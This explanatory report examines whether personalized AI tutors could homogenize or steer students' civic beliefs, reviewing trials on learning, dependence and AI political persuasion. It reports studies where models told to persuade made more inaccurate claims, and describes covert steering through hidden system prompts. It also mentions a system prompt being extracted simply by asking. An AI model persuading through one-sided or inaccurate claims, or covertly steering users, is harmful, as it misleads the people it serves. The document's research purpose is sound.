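# Personalized AI Tutors and the Risk of Homogenized or Steered Civic Belief

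## What is an AI tutor, and what would it mean to homogenize or steer civic belief?

An AI tutor is a chatbot that teaches one student at a time. Some universities and software firms build tutors for a particular course, but many students use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Either way, the student types a question in ordinary language and gets back an explanation, a hint or another question, adapted to what the student has written so far. The answer is written by a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Few companies can afford to train the best of these models, so most tutors run on a model from one of those companies, which is the tutor's provider. The school or firm that builds the tutor is usually the provider's customer.

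AI tutors answer questions about history, economics and government as readily as questions about algebra, so they can affect civic belief, meaning what a person thinks is true or right about government, policy, history and public life. People have very different expectations of what that effect will be.

One expectation is that AI will give every citizen the kind of patient private teacher that wealthy families have always been able to buy and most others have not. *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of a tutoring setting in ChatGPT, includes a testimonial, chosen by the company, from a college student who finally understood a mathematical idea after three hours with a tutor that kept answering questions. Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of the education non-profit Khan Academy, points out that struggling students can easily sit out an ordinary class discussion,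 whereas each of them can debate Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, or question a simulated historical figure. A citizen could use the same tool to ask what a bill would do, or to hear the best case against their own party, without embarrassment. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Sal Khan concedes that the first version changed learning less than many had hoped, though he rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring failed.

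The other expectation is that a few companies will teach everyone. Truthout's 2025 opinion piece *Educational AI Risks Becoming an Authoritarian Vehicle for Thought Control* imagines a student in 2030 who asks the classroom AI about critical race theory and is told only that it is a dangerous ideology. The piece argues that thousands of teachers can refuse an order, whereas a few engineers could change every lesson with one update. The essay is openly partisan, but its point about centralized control would apply to a government of any party. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, add that tutoring is private. Because nobody else sees a chat, rivals can't challenge a falsehood in front of the same audience, as they can when a newspaper prints one.

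Both expectations rest on the fact that one program can teach any number of people separately and cheaply, and the same tutor could fulfill both.

### From a typed question to an answer

Suppose a sixteen-year-old preparing a civics essay asks an AI tutor whether taxes on the wealthy should be increased. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser, 2026) describes a tutor for a beginners' Python course, and a civics tutor could use the same parts. The student's browser sends the question to a program called the prompt manager, which tags it with an identifier for the conversation and can add the exercise on the screen and the student's work so far. A search through the course's slides, examples and assignments supplies relevant passages. All of this goes to an OpenAI model together with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a student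 usually never sees, so the student may have written only one line of the long text the model receives. The model's answer travels back the same way.

A lean could enter at several points, beginning with the model itself. The provider first trains it on a mass of text (pretraining) and then adjusts how it answers, including its tone and its handling of contested questions (post-training). Researchers disagree about which stage matters more. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small models before and after post-training by making them pick sides in invented clashes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft. Six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. But the other Chinese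 models ended near neutral or below it, and seven coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as six to one about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that a forced choice may fail to reveal a lean that existed before post-training.

Other work gives pretraining a larger role. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that a measure of general bias, not specifically political bias, was 17.8% after pretraining and rose at every later stage, reaching 51.5%. Post-training often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores draft answers, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces the reward model's leanings to the text it was pretrained on. A model can therefore acquire a default slant, a political lean in its ordinary answers that no user asked for, without anyone at the provider intending it.

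The system prompt is easier to change. When OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025, the tutor consisted of custom instructions on top of an ordinary model. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got the model to print them by asking. The lines he published cover how to teach, telling the model to find out the student's level, guide with small steps, and not do the homework. This short text turns a general chatbot into a teacher, and a few more lines could make that teacher partisan. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, makes balance the default. Its sample answer to the question about taxing the wealthy offers revenue and fairness on one side, and lost investment and capital flight on the other. But a developer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, may override that default. In another example, a developer's instruction to answer as an opponent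 of affirmative action changes a neutral reply to a flat "No", and OpenAI notes that the person asking may not know why.

Providers hold their own products to a stricter rule than their customers' products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, organizations that administer their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, has a similar arrangement. According to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), it rewards even-handed answers in training and also asks for them in its own app's system prompt, but customers who build on the model may configure it to reflect their own values. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness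 scores of 95% and 96% for two newer models. The method scores single answers to single prompts rather than conversations over a term of tutoring, and a school's tutor would not automatically have the app's system prompt.

Course material also shapes a tutor's answers. Groher and colleagues designed their tutor to answer only from the course's documents and to decline questions outside them. In a Python course, this keeps the help relevant. In a civics course, it would let whoever chose the readings decide which arguments about taxing the wealthy the tutor can present, much as a textbook committee does now for textbooks.

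Last, the tutor stores information about the student. Khan Academy has tested giving Khanmigo a summary of a student's recent right and wrong answers, a list of skills not yet mastered, and the previous day's chats on the same skill. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, study mode can draw on saved memories and past chats, for instance to recall a student's goals or preferred style of explanation. If the student complained angrily about taxes in those chats, the memory could also affect the next answer about taxes.

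How far a lean spreads depends on which part of the tutor it is in. A lean in the underlying model can reach every tutor built on that model, while a slanted reading list affects one course and a tutor's memory of a student affects only that student. Leans can also move between layers. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to eventually train study mode's behaviour into its main models, where it could not be printed out as Willison did with the prompt.

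### Four different things that could happen to a class

Imagine thirty students who all write about taxing the wealthy with the same tutor.

In the first version of the class, every student gets something like OpenAI's balanced sample answer. Fifteen essays are for and fifteen against, but all thirty argue from revenue, fairness, investment and capital flight. The girl whose parents run a small firm might have asked how anyone values a business that is not for sale, but she never does. This is homogenization, a fall in the variety of beliefs, arguments or errors across a population, and it happens here even though nobody planned it and each answer was fair.

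Now suppose an official in the education ministry adds a line to the system prompt telling the tutor to leave out capital flight. Every sentence the students read is still true, but more students come out in favour of the tax. This is steering, which means deliberately moving many people's beliefs in a chosen direction by changing what the tutor says. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering, alongside outright manipulation. Steering differs from a default slant because somebody chose the direction, but a reader couldn't tell this from the essays alone, since a default slant could produce exactly the same thirty essays.

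Fragmentation is the opposite of homogenization. Suppose two students share a desk, one from a family that resents taxes and one from a family that depends on public services. The tutor has both students' histories in memory and gives each a fluent case for what they already thought, so their views move further apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this belief reinforcement and argue that it can coexist with homogenization, since a model may be moderate on average and still shift towards each user's views. The two students might reach opposite conclusions while sharing a vocabulary and blind spots.

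The fourth possibility is that the students get better at thinking. Suppose twelve of the thirty begin the term believing that a pay rise into a higher tax bracket means paying the higher rate on all their income. The tutor has them work through a payslip, and by the end all thirty know that in an ordinary bracket system the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. Their beliefs have converged because they have all learned something true, but a survey that measured only variety would record this as homogenization. Evidence that students agree more than they used to therefore shows very little unless we also know what they agree on and how they came to agree.

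A student who reaches the truth by trusting the tutor is still not exercising independent judgment, which is the ability to weigh reasons and evidence, and to notice and correct a source's mistakes, without relying on that source. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) says a person has offloaded a belief onto an AI system if the system's output helped cause the belief, the person then reasons or acts on it, and the belief persists. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary testimony because the system frames the claim in a way the person would not have come up with alone. But a good teacher does that too, and a student who learned tax brackets from her would meet all three conditions. The definition therefore identifies dependence on a source but not whether that dependence does harm. A more informative test is to put the bracket mistake in a later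 answer from the tutor and count how many of the thirty catch it.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

Researchers use randomized trials to test whether a tutor changes opinions. They randomly assign people to the tutor or to some alternative, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should match on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the tutor. Khan Academy's product tests follow the same logic. Across 608,000 tutoring threads, it compared how often students solved the next problem unaided when Khanmigo did and didn't have the summary of recent answers.

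Unlike an answer to a maths problem, a view on taxing the wealthy can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers place it on a scale, say from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Because scales differ between studies, researchers often express a change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. If answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an SD of 25 points, about two thirds of people are within 25 points of the average, and a shift of 2.5 points is 0.1 SD.

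A shift in standard deviations (SD) can be converted into a number of people. If opinion is normally distributed around the dividing line between against and in favour, it splits 50–50. Moving everyone 0.1 SD in one direction then takes about 4 people in 100 across the line and makes the split 54–46. A shift of 0.5 SD takes about 19 across. If only 16 in 100 are in favour at the start, a 0.1 SD shift towards favour adds between two and three, so small effects matter most where the public is closely divided. An average shift of 0.1 SD could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by a full SD and the rest didn't move.

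### The chain behind any claim of mass influence

A trial shows what an exchange did to the people in the trial. Getting from there to a generation takes more steps, and as a rough sum they multiply:

*average shift ≈ share of students who use the tutor × exchanges on the topic per user × shift per exchange × fraction that lasts × net direction*

Net direction is 1 if the shifts all point the same way across students and models, and 0 if they cancel out.

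Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose 60% of students use the tutor, the topic comes up three times, each exchange moves a view by 0.1 SD, 40% of that shift lasts, and half of the movement cancels out. The result is 0.036 SD, or between one and two people in 100 on an evenly divided question. With ten exchanges and every shift in the same direction, it becomes 0.24 SD, or nine to ten people in 100. Each set of inputs would seem reasonable to some people, which is why those who disagree about the danger are so often arguing from different assumptions. If any term is zero, the result is also zero, so a persuasion experiment, which estimates only the third term, cannot establish mass influence alone, even if it finds a large effect. Guingrich and colleagues warn that updates to a few very widely used models could shift beliefs in one direction. Their claim concerns the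 first and last terms, and the other three still need evidence.

The multiplication is crude because it treats every exchange as adding the same amount, when the tenth conversation about taxes probably moves a student less than the first. It also tracks only the average, which stays the same if the tutor pushes the two desk-mates apart by equal amounts or draws everyone towards the middle. Detecting either change requires comparing how widely the answers spread before and after. That comparison would still miss the class that divided fifteen to fifteen on the same four arguments, because someone has to read the essays to see that the students' arguments were the same.

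## Do AI tutors strengthen students' own judgment or stand in for it?

Students usually get more answers right with a tutor open beside them, so researchers must test them again without it to find out what they have learned. People on each side of the argument still cite two early trials. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in an active-learning class and one through an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students learned roughly twice as much from the tutor, as measured by a test taken immediately afterwards.

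Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying result among Turkish high school students practising maths. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without it, but then did worse on an exam they took without help. The harm was smaller or absent among students who used a version of GPT-4 that guided them as a tutor would. Both GPT-4 groups used the same underlying model, so the difference seems to come from the kind of help it gave.

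### Tutors in ordinary schools

Trials this careful are rare. A Stanford team reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found strong causal evidence in only twenty, according to *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) from Accelerate, an American non-profit that commissions such research.

Khan Academy designed Khanmigo to ask guiding questions and withhold answers, so Bastani's result suggests it should at least be safe. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, in what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. Students who were behind in maths already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend that session on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo one click away, while the other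 grades carried on as before. The Khanmigo grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. The estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD, enough to move a student in the middle of the distribution past five or six of every 100 others.

The AI tutor may have contributed little to this gain. Earlier research on Khan Academy exercises without AI found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice, and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms. The Tennessee figure, 0.0072, falls between the two. Many of the comparison students also used maths software of some kind, so the trial could not separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises around it.

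The message logs from the second year make it more plausible that most of the benefit came from the exercises. Although 96% of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all the messages, 39% were bare answers to the tutor's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were requests for the answer or replies like "idk", and 9% were off topic. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that bare answers may be a natural response to a tutor that keeps asking questions. Still, they detected no change in how often students wrote when Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026.

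Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) followed primary school pupils in two districts who had scheduled time to use one. Among those who worked alone, 61% in one district and 53% in the other ever used it, and average use was two to five minutes a week, although the provider recommended at least 30. Giving pupils a human helper to encourage them added one to four minutes a week and had no detectable effect on their reading scores. The children who used the tutor tended to be those already doing well.

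A tutor can't do much to help or harm a student's judgment if the student rarely writes to it. Low use therefore weakens both the hopes for AI tutoring and the fears of mass influence, because both depend on the number of exchanges per student. But these tutors taught remedial maths and early reading, and adults scheduled the sessions. A teenager who asks ChatGPT about an election at home has chosen both the tool and the topic, and may well use it much more.

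Some tutors also attract more use than others. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice site that 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week on it, though only 6% used it for half an hour a week. Jing Liu, the University of Maryland researcher behind the study, suspects that students liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. However, the study did not randomly assign students to use the site, and students who are keener on maths would probably both practise more and score higher.

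Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues also ran a randomized trial at Liu's own university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. It covered 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Fifteen of the instructors, chosen at random, added a tutor based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to their course websites. Where instructors in both groups taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with the tutor. Students in those sections also took part less in online quizzes, discussions and assignments, by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their families to attend university.

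Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor caused any of this, mainly because only about 15% of students with access ever opened it. If the whole fall in grades came from that 15%, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a middling student to the bottom 1% of the class. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that grades were lower even among students who had access and never used the tutor. Perhaps instructors taught differently once they had the tool. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the study was randomized by instructor and included only 30, so a few harsh graders in one group could shift the result considerably. Across all courses, the fall was 0.29 SD and significant only at the 10% level. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More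 Questions Than Answers*, quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying "We don't have clear findings", although she is one of the paper's authors. The university has put off a wider launch.

The Maryland trial's evidence on how students behaved is easier to trust than its evidence on grades. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. Instructors could switch the tutor to a mode that guides students towards an answer, but only two ended the term with that mode on. The trial therefore included very little of the guided tutoring that reduced or avoided the harm in the Turkish trial.

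### Who does the reasoning

The most plausible explanation for the mixed results is that students learn to reason through practice, and some kinds of help leave them with less of it. In the tax bracket example, a student who works out the tax on a pay rise must split the income at the threshold, tax each part and check that the total makes sense. If the tutor prints a worked solution, the student only has to read it, but if the tutor asks which part of the income lies above the threshold, the student still has to do most of these steps.

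In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested how well people solve problems on their own after using an AI assistant. In the better controlled of their two experiments with fractions, 667 adults in the United States solved three easy problems alone and then worked through eleven more, some of them with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three final problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who hadn't, a gap of 0.20 SD after about a quarter of an hour. The evidence that they also gave up more easily is weaker. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants could have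 skewed the comparison. In the second experiment the difference was not significant. A third experiment found a similar pattern in reading comprehension, which is closer than fractions to what a citizen does with a news story.

The researchers then split the assisted group by how people said they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the assistant, and the 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%. The gap between the first two groups fits the explanation well, but people chose how to use the assistant. Ignoring it is unlikely to have taught anyone fractions, so the people who did were probably abler or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems did not differ significantly. Those who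 asked for answers may have been less able or determined. Bastani's comparison is stronger on this point because its students did not choose which version they got.

Two other experiments changed how much students had to do for themselves. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes a trial in which more than 6,000 Tennessee middle schoolers practised fractions with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group had to get the same skill right three times in a row before moving on. Students learned slightly more when they had to meet this requirement and the tutor also talked them through their mistakes. In a study covered by The Hechinger Report, Angel Chung and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave nearly 800 Taiwanese high school students the same AI tutor for a programming course and varied only the order of the problems. Students whose problems got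 harder or easier depending on their performance did better in the final exam than those given a fixed sequence. They also practised for about twice as long, which may fully explain their better results.

Restricting a tutor's help does not always improve learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomized 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD over the textbook alone, and students who could use it from the start did better than those who first had to read on their own. Unlike Bastani's restriction, which limited the kind of help students got, this one limited when they could get it. The students also knew they would be tested, so they had a reason to use the tutor to understand the text rather than to avoid reading it.

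Civics rarely gives students that reason. A student who has copied a method for adding fractions finds out at the next test that they haven't learned it. But a student who has adopted a tutor's four arguments about taxing the wealthy gets no such warning, because an essay that repeats all four will probably get a good mark.

### Learning about politics from a chatbot

People who use chatbots to learn about politics generally say that it works. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a voting-advice chatbot, which helps voters find out where parties stand. Users gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had gained understanding of the political landscape, and they liked being able to ask what difficult terms meant. But compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots, daily users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain, and people with a favourable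 attitude to AI also tended to report larger gains. Regular users may get more out of a chatbot, or people who like chatbots may rate them more highly, and self-reports can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime, air quality and unemployment with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to act as a tutor, rely on a set of news articles and invite people to reflect. Before and after each conversation, participants answered questions that tested their knowledge of the issue and rated their confidence in their own understanding.

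People gained more confidence when explanation made up a larger share of what the chatbot said, but they did not gain more knowledge (the total association was slightly negative and not significant). Furniturewala and colleagues argue that explanation helps people learn by engaging them mentally, but the statistic they report for that route is also negative (z = −2.25), which on its face means that more explanation went with less learning. Longer conversations went with larger gains in knowledge among people who used reflective language, such as "realize" or "understand", and among people who already felt capable of following politics. For others, talking longer made little difference.

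These are only correlations, since the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot explained. Participants could also improve on the knowledge test just by remembering what the chatbot had said, because its instructions included the questions from the first survey, it worked through them with each participant, and the second survey repeated them. The result on confidence still matters for civic belief, because a person who mistakenly feels better informed has less reason to check the next thing they hear.

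Students can also practise arguing with a chatbot. In *PS: Political Science & Politics*, Miller, Kelley and Staritz report that students who practised political discussion with an AI became more open to sharing their views, found more common ground and gained a little respect for opposing opinions. They describe these benefits as similar to those of discussion between people. Students have to produce and defend arguments in this kind of practice, and the learning trials suggest that doing so should help them progress, as long as the AI doesn't simply give in. It might suit shy students best, since their classmates won't hear their clumsy arguments. But these benefits don't establish better judgment, because a student could become more willing to speak and more courteous while remaining just as easy to fool.

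### Being right because the tutor was right

The most impressive results on civic belief come from conversations about conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people why they believed a particular theory, then had a chatbot respectfully present evidence against those reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) puts the fall in belief at 22% and describes it as durable. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence.

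This is good news about accuracy and, to some extent, about judgment. If people had simply been deferring to a machine, a chatbot without evidence should have persuaded them too. They seem to have responded to reasons, and since the change lasted, they did not need the chatbot constantly present to maintain it. But the chatbot found the evidence, chose what to include and fitted it to each person's argument. The believer only had to recognize a good reply. That is a real ability, but someone who has it can still be unable to answer the next false claim without help.

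A little arithmetic shows why accuracy alone can't tell the two apart. Suppose a student adopts the tutor's verdict on a share *d* of claims and judges the rest alone. If the tutor is right with probability *t* and the student with probability *s*, then

*accuracy with the tutor = d × t + (1 − d) × s*

A student who is right 60% of the time alone would be right 90% of the time by deferring to an always-correct tutor on three quarters of claims, without learning anything. If the tutor is wrong about some claims, because of a default slant or because someone has steered it, the same student would be right about only 15% of them. A student who had learned to judge claims, and was right 90% of the time without deferring, would get the same score as the first student when the tutor is right and would keep that score when it is wrong. People may defer less when the tutor is wrong, since a false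 claim is often harder to support.

Deferring to a more reliable source can be reasonable. Most people rely on doctors and encyclopaedias for things they could never check, and a student who is right 60% of the time benefits from listening to a source that is right 95% of the time. But the student also needs independent judgment to notice when the source is no longer reliable.

One way to test whether an AI tutor strengthens people's judgment is to have them assess new claims without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, where 80 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after they discussed the items with an AI, but was back at 60% on new items without it. These figures happen to match those of the student who defers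 to the tutor on three quarters of the claims and learns nothing.

Perhaps one session was too short for anyone to learn. In the month-long study, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge items alone, discuss items with GPT-4o and then judge new ones alone, in three rounds. People were 21% more accurate with the AI's help. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone straight after a discussion was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, especially for fakes. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may erode people's ability to detect misinformation.

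The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence that people failed to improve. Participants also judged items alone before each discussion, and their accuracy on those items did not change significantly. Each unaided test used only four new items. The decline also comes from comparing the same people at two dates, so boredom by the fourth week could account for some of it. Neither study found any sign that people had learned the skill. That failure is meaningful because, in other research cited by Rani and colleagues, teaching people about common fallacies made them better at spotting fake news.

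Their chatbot was built to persuade, though. It explained people's mistakes to them and reassured those who were right. If the maths trials are a guide, this kind of help is the least likely to teach a lasting skill. A tutor might do better if it asked what in the picture looked odd, or where else the story had appeared, and made the student answer before giving its own view. Comparing students who use that tutor with students who use a persuasive one, and with students who practise without AI, would test this explanation directly on civic material.

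Unaided tests still don't measure how students respond when their tutor is wrong, which is when independence matters most. Measuring that requires planted errors, like the bracket mistake in the imagined class of thirty. Studies of people making decisions with AI advice examine a similar situation. Rani and colleagues report that these studies repeatedly find people going along with the AI's mistakes, and that explanations sometimes make people defer more because the advice then looks more authoritative. Whether a term with a tutor makes students better or worse at resisting such mistakes is still an open question for schools. Answering it would require randomly assigning students to learn with or without a tutor, then testing them with planted errors.

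Several of the experiments on unaided performance could not have detected this, because the researchers took care to make the AI's answers correct. Grace Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the correct solutions in advance. For the month-long study, Rani and colleagues drew 55 news items and removed the six that their system got wrong. That made sense for a study of helpful conversations, but participants could have shown better judgment than the AI only on those six items.

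A test that plants errors in a tutor's statements would need to count how many true statements students challenge, as well as how many false ones. Suppose a civics tutor makes twenty statements about a tax bill, four of them false. A student who challenges all twenty catches every error but shows no judgment. A student who challenges five, including three of the false ones, misses one error but is much better at telling when to believe the tutor. Schools would have to correct the false statements before the students went home. They might also want to run the test more than once, since students who know that some statements are deliberately false will probably read more carefully for a while.

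## How far can an AI change political views, in experiments and in ordinary use?

When researchers tell an AI to change people's political views, it usually succeeds, at least for a while. But the researchers recruit the participants, choose the topic and pay them to discuss it. A company trying to steer its users would lack most of these advantages.

### Models told to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI for about nine minutes, then rated it again. The researchers had told the AI which side to argue. Across more than 91,000 conversations, covering 19 models and 707 issues, participants' opinions ended up an average of about 9 points closer to the AI's side than those of people who had no such conversation. If opinions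 on these issues have an SD of 25 points, as in the earlier invented example, that is a little under 0.4 SD.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training mattered more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they appear to differ only in their post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more draft replies would persuade the listener most, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. An organization could therefore build a persuasive civics tutor without help from a leading provider.

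The model's instructions also mattered. Of eight tested, the most effective was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from persuasion research, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

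Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but in Hackenburg's much larger experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. A tutor that remembers a student's opinions may therefore gain little persuasive power from that memory, and more from being able to reply.

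Making the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

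The evidence suggests that false claims were not what made the models persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made its claims somewhat less accurate but did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. Checking a tutor's facts would therefore not be enough to stop it from persuading students, because a long, one-sided list of true claims could probably persuade them too.

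People's opinions of well-known politicians are harder to move. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the candidates with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The scale measures preference, not votes, so someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote the same way.

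The effects were about three times larger when the same team ran the experiment before national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports a still larger shift, of more than ten points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had probably already made up their minds about Trump, but few had thought much about the law on psychedelics. Much of a civics course covers topics that students have likewise thought little about.

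The AI's effect again depended largely on facts, falling by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland when the researchers stopped it from citing them. About a third of the original effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them warier, since Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning weakens AI's persuasive effect.

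In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-leaning candidate, even though the researchers had told them to stick to the facts. In a popular classroom use of AI, the tutor argues each side of a question in turn. Students could therefore pick up more false beliefs from one side even if they hear both for equally long.

### AI against champion debaters

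Young people are also persuaded by teachers, parents and politicians, so an AI's influence is best judged against a person's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in text chats about British policy. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI shifted their views by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers from a fundraising firm and 4.7 for ordinary members of the public.

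All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to spend about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then shifted people's views by 9.7 points, not significantly more than before.

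The AI normally sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over them disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37, and participants said that its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less.

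The number of claims may not be the whole explanation, though. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but only tied with the coached debaters. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better, or made up for having fewer in ways that a count doesn't capture. The restriction also changed length and delay together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

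A tutor's designers decide how much it writes. Khanmigo often replies with a short guiding question, which leaves little room for claims. A general chatbot helping a student with an essay may send several hundred words at once, the style that gave AI its advantage over the debaters. The kind of tutoring that seems best for learning may therefore also be the least persuasive, but none of these experiments tested a tutor.

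Participants were poor at noticing false claims. When a larger share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate, participants were barely more likely to feel that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People who heard inaccurate claims were also just as likely to feel that they had learned a lot. Students' sense of having learned from a tutor is therefore a bad guide to whether it told them the truth.

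The AI could also get people to act. In another experiment, participants talked with an AI or with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of either the AI or the humans on donations. A shift of about 2 points that remains months after a 15-minute conversation is still remarkable, but it is much smaller than the result people usually quote.

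The comparison may also overstate AI's advantage over humans. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas students know and trust a good teacher by the spring term. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI might not beat someone the listener already knows and trusts.

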